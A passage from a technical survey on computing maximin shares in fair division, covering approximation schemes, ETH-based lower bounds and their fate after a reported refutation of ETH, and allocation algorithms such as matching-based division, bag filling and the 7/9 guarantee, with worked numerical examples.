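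| Scheme | Exponent of 2, up to a constant | ε = 1/10 | ε = 1/44 | ε = 1/100 | Stated for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen's earlier scheme | (1/ε)² log³(1/ε) | 3,700 | 315,000 | 2.9 million | makespan |
| Jansen, Klein and Verschae | (1/ε) log⁴(1/ε) | 1,200 | 39,100 | 195,000 | makespan and smallest load |
| Jansen and Rohwedder | (1/ε) log²(1/ε) | 110 | 1,300 | 4,400 | makespan |
| Berndt and colleagues | (1/ε) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) | 58 | 590 | 1,800 | makespan |

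The numbers in the table are calculated with every hidden constant set to 1, so they are useful for comparing the formulas but not for predicting running times.

The second-to-last row probably extends to the maximin share. An agent who wants to know whether she can reach a threshold t can delete every configuration worth less than t and run Jansen and Rohwedder's algorithm on the rest. The program has the same number of constraints, and its coefficients grow by at most a constant factor. With the rounding of Jansen, Klein and Verschae, this should give 2^{O((1/ε) log²(1/ε))} for the share as well, though this is an inference from the two constructions. It is less clear whether the last row extends too. Berndt and colleagues leave out the small jobs and add them greedily at the end, which can reduce the smallest load by 5 per cent no matter how small the jobs are. They also pair each very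 large job with the largest other job that fits beside it, which makes sense only when every load has an upper limit.

In the newest result on integer programs with few constraints, *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming* (November 2026), Chen, Mao and Zhang report a method found by GPT-6.2 Astra with almost no human input. For d constraints and coefficients up to N, it lowers the main factor in the running time from about N^(2d) to N^(1.9602d). They treat d as fixed and make no claim about scheduling. In an approximation scheme, d grows as ε shrinks, so the hidden factors that depend on d would matter. Even without them, the exponent would be only 2 per cent smaller.

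### A lower bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All four schemes in the table take time exponential in 1/ε, and there is evidence from 3-SAT that this is unavoidable. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT on s variables needs time 2^(cs) for some constant c > 0. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, which excludes only polynomial time.

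Chen, Jansen and Zhang (2013), in *On the optimality of exact and approximation algorithms for scheduling problems*, proved that, under ETH, no scheme for makespan has running time 2^{O((1/ε)^(1−δ))} plus a polynomial, for any δ > 0. Under ETH, the last three schemes in the table are therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a scheduling problem with a target K, such that a schedule with makespan K exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Each machine gets one job longer than K/2. These long jobs differ in length, so they leave gaps of different sizes, which the jobs representing variables and clauses must fill exactly. A scheme with ε = 1/(K + 1) can distinguish a makespan of K from one of K + 1, so a fast scheme would decide 3-SAT quickly.

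The bound is stronger when K is smaller. An older reduction had K of order s¹⁶, which would rule out only running times below about 2^((1/ε)^(1/16)). The hard part is designing a gap that only one particular pair of jobs can fill. If the jobs have lengths i·r and j, with r larger than every j, then a gap of i·r + j identifies both i and j, but its size is of order s². Chen and colleagues renumber the variables and add intermediate jobs so that the two numbers in a pair are always close together, which allows much smaller gaps. A simplified version of their construction uses 30s jobs on 9s machines, with K proportional to s^1.5. The full version reduces K to order s^(1+δ) for any fixed δ > 0.

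Chen and colleagues state the theorem for makespan. Extending it to the maximin share is an inference, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose we must decide whether a list of items can be split into n bundles, each worth at most K. If the items' total value exceeds nK, the answer is no. Otherwise, we add items worth 1 until the total is exactly nK.

- If the original items fit, the added ones can fill every bundle up to exactly K, so the share of the longer list is K.
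- If the share of the longer list is K, every bundle is worth exactly K, because that is the average. Removing the added items leaves bundles worth at most K.

The longer list has at most nK extra items, which is polynomial in s. A scheme for the share with ε = 1/(K + 1) returns a worst bundle worth more than K − 1 whenever the share is K, so it decides the question. The lower bound therefore also holds for maximin shares, and the dependence on 1/ε in the scheme of Jansen, Klein and Verschae was nearly optimal for both goals.

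### After the refutation

ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT on s variables in time

2^{O(s log log s / √(log s))},

and the exponent is eventually smaller than cs for every c > 0. The improvement is tiny at realistic sizes. For a million variables, log log s is about 4.3 and √(log s) about 4.5, so apart from the hidden constant the exponent is still nearly s.

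The NP-hardness results in the earlier sections do not depend on ETH. Computing a share is still strongly NP-hard and still has no FPTAS unless P = NP, because an algorithm that takes 2^(s/√(log s)) steps is far from polynomial. The bound of Chen and colleagues holds only if ETH is true, so it no longer rules out any algorithm.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on formulas of size s in time 2^(s^(1−δ)), for any δ > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with SH, because dividing s by √(log s) saves less than any fixed power of s. Brunner and colleagues also prove that if a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem with parameter N at most about s^b, then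 SH excludes running times of 2^(N^(1/b−δ)) times a polynomial.

Their list of lower bounds that survive does not include scheduling, so the following argument is an inference from their theorem. Suppose a scheme had a running time of 2^((1/ε)^0.9) plus a polynomial. With δ = 0.1, the reduction of Chen and colleagues gives K of the order of s^1.1. Running the scheme with ε = 1/(K + 1) would then decide 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.99) steps, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and SH rules this out. The same argument rules out any exponent 1 − δ below 1, because the reduction with the same δ would give about 2^(s^(1−δ²)) steps.

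The lower bound of Chen and colleagues therefore holds unchanged under SH, for both makespan and the maximin share, because it never ruled out logarithmic savings in the exponent. Even under ETH, it did not exclude a running time of 2^((1/ε)/log(1/ε)). If SH also fails, but 3-SAT still needs time 2^(s^β) for some β < 1, the same reduction gives a weaker bound, which excludes schemes whose running time has exponent (1/ε)^γ with γ < β.

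Replacing ETH with SH affects some related bounds more. For makespan on a fixed number of machines, Chen and colleagues proved from ETH that the number of machines must appear almost linearly in the exponent of 1/ε, as it does in the FPTAS described earlier. They assume a faster algorithm exists, pick a large constant number of machines, and derive an algorithm for 3-SAT with running time 2^(cs), where c is small. That contradicts ETH but not SH. Letting the number of machines grow as a small power of s appears to make the proof work under SH, provided the assumed algorithm has a single running-time bound that holds for all numbers of machines.

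### Computing a share in practice

Most agents do not need an approximation scheme. When the longest-first rule and the truncated average T give different bounds and the values are small, the table of loads can give the exact maximin share. For example, if an agent spreads 1,000 points over twenty items and divides the items into three bundles, the table has at most about a million pairs of loads.

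When there are too many bundles for the table, the usual approach is an integer program. Let x(j, b) be 1 if item j goes into bundle b and 0 otherwise, and maximise z subject to two conditions:

- for every bundle b, the sum of v(j) · x(j, b) over all items j is at least z;
- for every item j, the sum of x(j, b) over all bundles b is 1.

With sixty items and ten bundles there are 600 such variables, which makes a small program for a commercial solver. The configuration program has far more variables, but its solution does not have to specify which of two equally valuable items goes in which bundle. A solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on z.

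This formulation has two weaknesses. First, the fractional problem always has the value A/n, the average, because the solver can put 1/n of every item into every bundle. Setting the oversized items aside first lowers this value to T. Second, the bundles are interchangeable, so every partition into ten bundles appears up to 10! (about 3.6 million) times under different numberings.

Branch-and-bound algorithms for machine covering address both problems directly. They place the items one by one, branch on the possible bundles for each item, and abandon a branch once a bound shows that it cannot beat the best partition found so far. Suppose the items 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 must be divided into three bundles. The longest-first rule gives 8, and T is 10. Since the total is 30, reaching 10 requires every bundle to be worth exactly 10. The second 5 can join the first or go into an empty bundle,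 and the two empty bundles are equivalent, so only one needs a branch. If the fives go together, that bundle is full. Putting the two fours together would then leave a gap of 2 that no item fits, so the search abandons that branch. With the fours apart, two threes complete each remaining bundle. The search can stop there without trying the fives apart, because no partition can exceed T.

Mohamed Haouari and Mahdi Jemmali published an exact algorithm of this kind for machine covering in 2008, combining upper and lower bounds with a branching rule that avoids symmetric copies. In 2017, Rico Walter, Martin Wirth and Alexander Lawrinenko introduced stronger bounds and rules that discard partial schedules when some other schedule is certain to be at least as good. Their method did especially well with few jobs per machine. Such algorithms have no good worst-case guarantee on running time, but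 they return an exact share and a proof that it is optimal.

Parameterised algorithms give a good worst-case guarantee when some feature of the list is small, such as the number of different item values, d. *Exact and Approximate High-Multiplicity Scheduling on Identical Machines* (Jansen, Kahler and Zwanger, 2024) solves both makespan and max-min scheduling exactly in time (log v)^(2^{O(d)}) times a polynomial in the input length, where v is the largest value. The input lists each value once with its number of copies, so a million identical items take up only a few digits. Most of the items can be placed in advance so that no bundle needs to receive more than 2dv afterwards, and the running time then doesn't depend on how large the original loads were. *New Algorithm for Combinatorial n-folds and Applications* (Jansen, Kahler and colleagues, 2024) achieves v^{O(d)} times a polynomial for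 both goals, even on machines with different speeds. With five different values, and again setting the hidden constants to 1, the first bound is smaller only when the values have about ten digits or more. Nobody knows whether a running time of the form f(d) times a polynomial in the input length is possible for either goal.

The number of bundles n and the largest value v can also serve together as parameters. Jansen, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *FPT Algorithms using Minimal Parameters for a Generalized Version of Maximin Shares*, study a more general problem in which items also have processing times and deadlines. Without deadlines, they compute the share in time f(n, v) times a fixed polynomial in the input length. The table of loads is also polynomial in m for fixed n, but the exponent of m grows with n.

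Jansen, Kahler and Zwanger also give a scheme whose error is at most εv, where v is the value of the largest item, rather than a fraction of the share. It runs in time (nv)^{O(1/ε)}. After the oversized items are removed, v is at most T, which is at most twice the share, so the relative error is at most 2ε. If the largest item is worth only a tenth of the share, the relative error is at most ε/10. This scheme is a better choice than those in the table above for lists of many small items with small integer values.

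Berndt and colleagues implemented their scheme for makespan, which has a relative guarantee. They aimed for an error below 2/11, about 18.2 per cent, which is the guarantee of MULTIFIT. They believe this is the best guarantee of any polynomial-time algorithm for makespan that is not an approximation scheme. Their implementation solves an integer program with a sequence of fast Fourier transforms whose size depends on ε and not on the jobs, so running times vary little between job lists. At ε ≈ 17.29 per cent, the ordinary configuration program would need transforms on 49¹² numbers, about 2 × 10²⁰. Merging jobs reduces this to 5¹², about 244 million, which a computer can handle.

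They also use an optimisation program to choose the rounded sizes, because the general rounding method does not always give the fewest sizes for a particular ε. The resulting implementation runs in reasonable time at a precision better than 2/11, but they describe this as the limit of what it can do. Its schedules were about as good as those of much simpler algorithms.

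## Allocation algorithms that start from approximate shares

An approximation scheme run for one agent produces a partition of the goods, and the value of the worst bundle estimates her maximin share. Algorithms that divide goods among agents with different valuations use both the estimate and the partition. The estimate sets the agent's threshold, the value at which she accepts a bundle and leaves. The partition is useful when one agent divides the goods for everybody and the others say which bundles they would accept.

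### How an error in the share affects the allocation

Let tᵢ be the estimate for agent i. Many algorithms set her threshold at αtᵢ for some fixed fraction α, and guarantee that if tᵢ ≤ MMSᵢ for every agent, then every agent gets a bundle worth at least αtᵢ to her. If each estimate is also at least (1 − ε)MMSᵢ, agent i's bundle Aᵢ satisfies

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ αtᵢ ≥ α(1 − ε) MMSᵢ.

Using approximate shares instead of exact ones multiplies each agent's guarantee by 1 − ε. The errors do not add up over the agents, because each guarantee depends only on the estimate of that agent's own share.

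Underestimating an agent's share only lowers her own threshold. The condition tᵢ ≤ MMSᵢ holds automatically when tᵢ is the value of the worst bundle in a partition she has found, since no partition's worst bundle can be worth more than the share. She should therefore take tᵢ from the final partition, not from the rounded problem, whose optimum can exceed the share. In the example with the heap of tiny items and λ = 4, the share is 18, the real partition gives 17.5, and the optimum of the rounded problem is 20.25.

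Overestimates can make the thresholds impossible to meet. Suppose three agents all value four goods at 100, 5, 4 and 3, so each has a share of 5. If they use the average, 37⅓, as their estimate and α is 7/9, each threshold is about 29. One agent takes the good worth 100, and the other two have only 12 to divide between them. When all valuations are identical, no allocation gives everyone more than the share, so with α = 7/9 an overestimate by a factor above 9/7 always leads to failure. A smaller overestimate may do no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies. If a method can err by a factor of 1 + ε upwards or 1 − ε downwards, dividing its answer by 1 + ε ensures that the estimate never exceeds the share and is at least 1 − 2ε times the share.

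Some proofs assume exact shares, and some also assume a maximin partition. An approximate partition is enough for these too. Within each bundle, the agent lowers the values of the goods until the bundle is worth exactly tᵢ. For example, from the partition {13, 6}, {9, 6}, {9, 6} with tᵢ = 15, she lowers the 13 to 9. The lowered values add up to ntᵢ and the partition splits them equally, so it is a maximin partition for these values and their maximin share is exactly tᵢ. An algorithm that needs exact shares can then run on the lowered values. The true values are at least as high, so the bundle the agent receives is worth at least αtᵢ to her.

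### Two agents

Cut-and-choose for two agents needs only the partition from an approximation scheme, not the share values. The first agent divides the goods with the scheme, so either bundle gives her at least 1 − ε times her maximin share. The second agent takes the bundle he prefers, which gives him at least his full share without his having to estimate it.

With only two bundles, the cutter can use an FPTAS to make her loss very small with little computation. If one agent's exact share is easy to compute, that agent can cut, and neither agent loses anything.

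### Removing one good and one agent

With three or more agents, algorithms usually serve some of them early and continue with the rest. The remaining agents then need to know how their shares change. Let MMSᵢ(k, S) be agent i's share when k agents divide the set of goods S, and let M be the set of all goods. The monotonicity lemma states that removing any one good g together with one other agent never lowers her share:

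MMSᵢ(n − 1, M without g) ≥ MMSᵢ(n, M).

The proof starts from a maximin partition for agent i. Removing g and moving the other goods from its bundle into the remaining bundles leaves n − 1 bundles. None of these has lost value, so each is still worth at least agent i's original share. This step works for any value of g, and the first half of the argument for the truncated average also used it.

The share often rises when an agent leaves with one good. In the example with goods worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6 and three agents, it is 15. It becomes 18, from {9, 9} and {6, 6, 6}, if one agent leaves with the 13, and 21 if one leaves with a 6. An algorithm can therefore give an agent any single good that meets her threshold without lowering the others' shares, even if they value the good highly.

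Removing an agent along with two goods, however, can lower the share of the remaining agents. If one agent leaves with the 13 and a 9, the goods worth 9, 6, 6 and 6 remain for two agents, and the share drops to 12. Any algorithm that hands out larger bundles has to limit this loss.

### One agent divides for the others

Procaccia and Wang, in the first version of the work by Kurokawa and colleagues, measured the possible loss with a number ρₙ. Suppose some agents leave, and the goods they take are worth on average at most λ · MMSᵢ per departing agent to agent i. For small enough λ, her share of what is left, among the agents who remain, must be at least λ · MMSᵢ. The largest λ for which this always holds is ρₙ. Its value is

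ρₙ = 2n / (3n − 1) for odd n,

and for even n it is the same as for n − 1. It equals 3/4 for three or four agents and falls towards 2/3 as n grows.

A three-agent example shows why ρ₃ cannot exceed 3/4. Suppose agent i values three goods at 3/4 each and three at 1/4 each, so her share is 1. One agent leaves with the three small goods, worth 3/4 in total. The remaining two agents then divide three goods worth 3/4 each, so one bundle contains a single good and her share falls to 3/4. With five agents, the same construction uses five goods worth 5/7 each and five worth 2/7 each, and two agents leave with the small goods.

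Amanatidis and colleagues turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees each agent 2/3 − ε of their maximin share, for any number of agents. It works as follows, with ε′ = 3ε/4.

1. For each agent, run the approximation scheme to get an estimate tᵢ between (1 − ε′)MMSᵢ and MMSᵢ. Her threshold is (1 − ε′)ρₙtᵢ.
2. Pick one of the remaining agents as the divider. She uses the scheme to divide the remaining goods into as many bundles as there are remaining agents.
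3. Draw a graph with the remaining agents on one side and the bundles on the other. Connect an agent to every bundle that meets her threshold.
4. Find a maximum matching, that is, pair as many agents as possible with different bundles they accept. If everyone has a partner, hand out the bundles and stop.
5. Otherwise, find the blocked agents. These are the agents without a partner, the agents who hold a bundle that a blocked agent would accept, and so on along the chain. Everyone else takes her bundle and leaves.
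6. Return to step 2 with the blocked agents and all the goods that remain. A single remaining agent takes everything.

The matching assigns every bundle that a blocked agent accepts to another blocked agent. If such a bundle were unmatched, shifting partners along the chain would produce a larger matching. There are therefore more blocked agents than bundles they accept, and every blocked agent values each bundle removed in step 5 below the agent's threshold.

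In the following example, the estimates are exact and each threshold is 3/4 of the share.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 11.25 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.75 |

Agent 1 divides the goods into {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}. Both other agents accept only {a, d}, so this division cannot satisfy them both. If agent 2 took {a, d}, agent 3 would be left with a bundle worth at most 3. Instead, agent 1 leaves with {b, e}, and the other two divide a, c, d and f. Agent 2 forms {a, c} and {d, f}, each worth 11 to agent 2, and agent 3 takes {a, c}, which it values at 13.

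The algorithm always works because the divider accepts all of her own bundles. Each bundle removed earlier was worth less than ρₙ · MMSᵢ to every agent who remains, so by the definition of ρₙ, the divider's share of the remaining goods is at least ρₙ times her original share. The scheme gives every bundle at least 1 − ε′ times that remaining share, which is enough to meet her threshold.

The divider is therefore never blocked. Otherwise, the blocked agents would together accept every bundle, and there would have to be more blocked agents than there are agents in total. At least one agent leaves in every round, so the algorithm runs the scheme at most 2n times.

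An agent who leaves with a bundle has at least

(1 − ε′)ρₙtᵢ ≥ (1 − ε′)²ρₙ · MMSᵢ > (1 − 2ε′) · ⅔ · MMSᵢ = (⅔ − ε) · MMSᵢ.

One factor of 1 − ε′ accounts for the error in the estimate, and the other for the error in the divider's partition. For example, guaranteeing 65 per cent of each share means setting ε = 1/60 and running the scheme with ε′ = 1/80.

The original algorithm of Procaccia and Wang guarantees the full 2/3, but in polynomial time only when the number of agents is constant. The room for error comes from the gap between ρₙ and 2/3. For every n,

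ρₙ ≥ ⅔ · (1 + 1/(3n − 1)) = ⅔ · 3n/(3n − 1),

so with ε = 1/(3n) the product (1 − ε)ρₙ is still at least 2/3. But an approximation scheme is polynomial only for fixed ε. Its running time is exponential in 1/ε, which is now 3n. Ten agents already need an error of about 3 per cent, and a hundred need 0.3 per cent. An FPTAS would solve the problem, but strong NP-hardness rules one out unless P = NP. Amanatidis and colleagues fix ε independently of n and accept a guarantee slightly below 2/3.

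They also removed a second source of exponential time. Procaccia and Wang chose the agents who stay by looking for the largest group, not including the divider, that accepts no more bundles than it has members, which can mean checking up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups. They instead found a suitable group in polynomial time by computing a maximum matching and following the chains that start from the unmatched agents.

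The journal version by Kurokawa and colleagues achieves the same fraction ρₙ with a different algorithm. Agents first take any single good that meets their threshold. The remaining agents each pick one good in order, then a second in reverse order. The algorithm later gives leftover goods to agents whom nobody envies, letting agents exchange bundles where necessary. It uses the shares as thresholds throughout but needs a partition only if two agents remain, in which case they cut and choose. Using approximate values therefore loses one factor of 1 − ε instead of two, and the guarantee is (1 − ε)ρₙ.

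Feige (2025), in *The Residual Maximin Share*, defined a fairness standard based on the reasoning behind these algorithms. An agent's residual maximin share is the largest t such that, after any number of other agents each leave with a bundle worth less than t to her, she can still divide the remaining items into bundles worth at least t to her, one for each remaining agent. An allocation that gives every agent her residual maximin share always exists, and for additive valuations this share is at least 2/3 of the maximin share.

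### Three agents

With three agents, Amanatidis and colleagues improve the guarantee from 3/4 to 7/8 − ε by making better use of the choice in step 5. If some agent values a single good at 7/8 or more of her estimate, she takes it and the other two divide the rest by cut and choose, which is safe by the monotonicity lemma. Otherwise agent 1 divides the goods into three bundles. The hard case, as in the example, is when agents 2 and 3 would accept only the same bundle.

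Agent 1 can then take either of the other two bundles. This algorithm tries both, whereas the general algorithm uses whichever one the matching contains. In each case, agent 2 divides the remaining goods into two bundles. She keeps the partition whose less valuable bundle is worth more to her, and agent 3 chooses between its two bundles. Using approximate partitions for agent 2 again multiplies the guarantee by 1 − ε. Later work has raised the guarantee for three agents to 8/9 and then 11/12.

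### Bag filling

Most stronger guarantees for larger groups come from a simpler procedure, which adds goods one at a time to a bag until its contents meet some agent's threshold. That agent takes the bag and leaves. *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) compares this procedure to the moving-knife method for cutting a cake, in which a knife moves slowly along the cake until someone calls out to stop.

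A guarantee of half the share takes only a few lines to prove. We scale each agent's values so that her estimate is 1, which makes her share at least 1, and set every threshold at 1/2.

First, whenever an agent values a single good at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves. By the monotonicity lemma, the shares of the others stay at 1 or more. When this stops, k agents remain, and each values every remaining good at less than 1/2 and all of them together at k or more. Then the bag filling starts. Before its last good is added, a bag is worth less than 1/2 to every waiting agent, and that good is also worth less than 1/2, so the full bag is worth less than 1 to everyone who does not take it. After j bags, each waiting agent therefore values the remaining goods at more than k − j, which is at least 1, so the next bag can always be filled.

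The argument for one agent does not depend on the other agents' estimates. An agent with an overestimate may end up with nothing, but everyone whose estimate is at most her share still gets half of it.

The same calculation works for a threshold of α as long as every good is worth at most 1 − α. For example, if no good is worth more than 1 per cent of anyone's share, bag filling guarantees everyone 99 per cent of their share, so the difficulty comes entirely from large goods.

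The algorithms first convert the problem into one where all agents rank the goods in the same order. Siddharth Barman and Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy showed that any approximation guarantee for the converted problem carries over to the original. The conversion sorts each agent's values from largest to smallest, so that good j is everyone's j-th favourite. This does not change the agents' shares, which depend only on the list of values. After allocating the sorted goods, the algorithm goes through them in order, and the owner of sorted good j picks her favourite remaining original good. At most j − 1 original goods have been taken by then, so one of her top j is still available, and her pick is worth at least as much to her as sorted good j.

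When k agents remain and the goods are sorted from most to least valuable as u₁, u₂, …, some larger bundles are safe to give away, such as the pair {uₖ, uₖ₊₁}. Any agent's maximin partition puts the k + 1 most valuable goods into k bundles, so some bundle contains two of them. The agent can swap these two for uₖ and uₖ₊₁, which are worth no more, so no other bundle loses value. Removing uₖ and uₖ₊₁ and spreading the rest of that bundle over the others leaves k − 1 bundles worth at least as much as before. In the example with six goods, removing the third and fourth, worth 9 and 6, leaves 13, 9, 6 and 6 for two agents, and the share is still 15.

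The same argument applies to the triple in positions 2k − 1 to 2k + 1 and to the four goods in positions 3k − 2 to 3k + 1. Researchers call these steps reductions. If the pair meets no agent's threshold α, every good from position k + 1 on is worth less than α/2 to every agent. If the triple also meets no agent's threshold, every good from position 2k + 1 on is worth less than α/3 to every agent.

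This explains why 3/4 was a natural barrier. If a bag is worth less than α before it receives a last good worth less than α/3, its final value is below 4α/3, which is at most 1 only when α ≤ 3/4. Even at 3/4 the proof is not immediate, because the first good in a bag may be worth almost 3/4 and the second almost 3/8, so the bag may be worth more than 1 before any small good is added. A proof then has to show that other bags make up for the excess.

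### From 3/4 to 7/9

Mohammad Ghodsi and colleagues proved in 2017 that an allocation giving every agent 3/4 of her maximin share always exists. Jugal Garg and Setareh Taki raised this to 3/4 + 1/(12n), where n is the number of agents, and with Hannaneh Akrami and Eklavya Sharma they later reached 3/4 plus the smaller of 1/36 and 3/(16n − 4). Both additions shrink toward zero as n grows. Akrami and Garg were the first to beat 3/4 by a constant that doesn't depend on n, with 3/4 + 3/3836. The constant 3/3836 is the value of 3/(16n − 4) at n = 240.

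In October 2025, Heidari and colleagues proved a guarantee of 10/13, about 0.769. Earlier reductions take goods from fixed positions in the list, but theirs choose the smallest good in a bundle from as late in the list as possible, which leaves better goods for the other agents. Removing such a bundle can lower another agent's share, so the proof tracks how the values changed and recovers part of the loss later. When several agents could take the same bundle, the algorithm assigns it provisionally and can reassign it at the end of the reductions.

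The current record is 7/9, by Huang and Zhou (2025), in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*. With k agents left, their algorithm has three cases:

- If some agent accepts {u₁, uₖ₊₁}, it looks for the least valuable partner for u₁ that still satisfies somebody.
- If no agent accepts that pair but some agent accepts {u₁, uₖ₊₁, u₂ₖ₊₁}, it does the same with a triple.
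- If that fails too, it puts these three goods in a bag and adds goods from position 3k + 1 on.

In each case it first tries the reductions that apply. Their failure limits how much the bundle can be worth to an agent who is still waiting. With her estimate scaled to 1, the bounds are:

| Bundle | Worth to a waiting agent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | less than 7/6 | u₁ is worth at most 7/9 and its partner less than 7/18 |
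| Triple | less than 28/27 | the first two goods are worth less than 7/9 and the third less than 7/27 |
| Bag | less than 35/36 | the bag was below 7/9 and the last good is worth less than 7/36 |

Bag filling therefore causes no loss. Only pairs and triples can remove goods worth more than 1 to a waiting agent, and most of the proof deals with them. For each waiting agent, Huang and Zhou maintain an imaginary partition with one bundle for each remaining agent, starting from her maximin partition. Each imaginary item corresponds to a different real good worth at least as much. When an agent takes a pair or triple, the proof deletes matching items and rearranges the rest. Some bundles may fall slightly below 1, but the waiting agent can still reach 7/9. The algorithm never computes these partitions. Huang and Zhou also verified their main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

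Any agent whose estimate is at most her share is guaranteed 7/9 of that estimate, whatever the other agents' estimates are. An agent left unserved when the algorithm ends must therefore have overestimated her share. In the example with goods worth 100, 5, 4 and 3 and estimates of 37⅓, two agents are left unserved, so their shares must be below 37⅓.

This algorithm cannot guarantee more than 7/9 of the maximin share. Suppose three identical agents value two goods at 7/9 each, three goods at 1/3 each, and many tiny goods at 4/9 in total. Each agent's maximin share is 1, because each 7/9 good can be bundled with half of the tiny goods, and the three 1/3 goods form the third bundle. But the algorithm gives the first two agents one 7/9 good each and the third agent the three 1/3 goods.

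### Which guarantees need the shares

The following table combines the history as Huang and Zhou summarise it with the decimal value for large n.

| Result | Proved to exist | For large n | Polynomial-time algorithm | Needs share estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurokawa and colleagues, Amanatidis and colleagues | 2/3 | 0.667 | 2/3 − ε | yes |
| Ghodsi and colleagues | 3/4 | 0.750 | 3/4 − ε | yes |
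| Garg and Taki | 3/4 + 1/(12n) | 0.750 | 3/4 | no |
| Akrami, Garg, Sharma and Taki | 3/4 + min{1/36, 3/(16n − 4)} | 0.750 | none listed | – |
| Akrami and Garg | 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.751 | none listed | – |
| Heidari and colleagues | 10/13 | 0.769 | 10/13 − ε | yes |
| Huang and Zhou | 7/9 | 0.778 | 7/9 | no |

The algorithms marked "no" start from upper bounds that are quick to compute. The table lists no polynomial-time algorithm for two of the existence results. If their proofs build the allocation in polynomial time from known shares and maximin partitions, lowering the values as described above turns the proofs into algorithms, with a further loss of ε.

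The loss matters more when a guarantee is only a little better than one that needs no estimates. To beat Garg and Taki's 3/4, the estimates must have an error below 1/40 for the 10/13 guarantee and below 1/960 for the 3/4 + 3/3836 guarantee. With every hidden constant set to 1, the algorithm of Jansen, Klein and Verschae takes about 2³²⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach an error of 1/40. So even before 7/9 became available without estimates, anyone using these algorithms in practice would have computed the shares exactly with an integer program instead.

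The fair-division website Spliddit used shares in this way. When no envy-free or proportional allocation of the goods existed, it solved an integer program to find an allocation that gave every user at least a fraction γ of her share, for the largest possible γ. Kurokawa and colleagues' theorem guaranteed a γ above 2/3. Underestimates tᵢ of the shares would be safe here too, since a fraction γ of tᵢ is at least γ(1 − ε) of the share. Since May 2016 the site has instead maximised the product of the users' values.

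The improvements from 3/4 to 7/9 mostly concern larger groups. The formula of Akrami, Garg, Sharma and Taki already gives 7/9 for up to seven agents, because 3/(16n − 4) is at least 1/36 when n ≤ 7. Better guarantees are known for three agents (11/12) and four agents (4/5). Huang and Zhou's result is new for eight or more agents.

### How much room is left

An instance by Ezra and Garbuz with four agents and eleven goods shows that no algorithm can guarantee more than 20/21 of the share for every number of agents. The best universal guarantee therefore lies between 7/9 and 20/21, or about 0.778 and 0.952. With four agents, no such instance has fewer goods, because an MMS allocation always exists with ten or fewer.

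The 20/21 bound comes from a small group, and it's unclear whether large groups must lose as much. Feige, Sapir and Tauber showed only that the unavoidable loss with n agents is at least 1/n⁴, which is a trillionth for a thousand agents, and asked whether it tends to zero as n grows. Ezra and Garbuz raised this lower bound to a constant times 1/(log n)² for all sufficiently large n, so if the loss does tend to zero, it does so slowly.

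The construction gives each agent a code, a string of k = 8⌈log₂ n⌉ zeros and ones, such that any two codes differ in at least a quarter of their positions. There are n + 5k goods, and the agents value them almost identically, apart from small corrections that depend on the codes. Every agent can divide the goods into n bundles of equal value, so her maximin share equals the average. But in any allocation that comes close to giving every agent her share, two special goods, P and Q, must go to different agents. The agent with Q needs nearly all of certain goods that match her own code. The partners of those goods then go to the agent with P, who can accept only a few partner goods that do not match her code. The two agents' codes would therefore have to be nearly the same, but they differ in at least a quarter of their positions, so no such allocation exists.

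The loss is small at realistic sizes. Each share is worth 204k³, while the shortfall is proportional to k. With 65,536 agents, k is 128, and even a shortfall of k would be only about three parts in ten million of a share. Under this bound, very large groups might still always get nearly their full shares, but the best proved guarantee for them is 7/9 of each share.

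## Allocation algorithms that avoid computing the shares

When an algorithm starts from estimated shares, its guarantee shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε, and the running time of the approximation scheme grows exponentially as ε falls. Garg and Taki (2019), in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares*, remark that such algorithms are not very useful in practice when ε is small. An integer program can find exact shares for short lists, but it has no good bound on its running time.

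An algorithm can avoid computing agent i's share by using an upper bound bᵢ that is quick to compute. If the agent receives at least αbᵢ, she also receives at least α times her share. But bᵢ may be so large that no allocation can give everyone αbᵢ, as happened with the average in the example with goods worth 100, 5, 4 and 3.

### Half the share, from the average

Amanatidis and colleagues give a simple algorithm that guarantees every agent half of her maximin share:

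1. For each remaining agent, divide her value for the remaining goods by the number of remaining agents.
2. If some agent values a single good at half of this average or more, she takes it and leaves. Return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, the remaining agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking her favourite remaining good, until no goods are left.

Suppose three agents divide six goods.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Average | Half of it | Share |
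|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 8 |

Every agent would accept good a, and agent 1 takes it. Agent 2's average falls from 15 to 10.5, while agent 3's stays at 9. Neither agent values any remaining good at half her average or more, so the two take turns. Starting with agent 2, they pick c, b, e, d and f in that order. Agent 2 ends with goods worth 14 to her, and agent 3 with goods worth 8 to her, which is exactly her maximin share.

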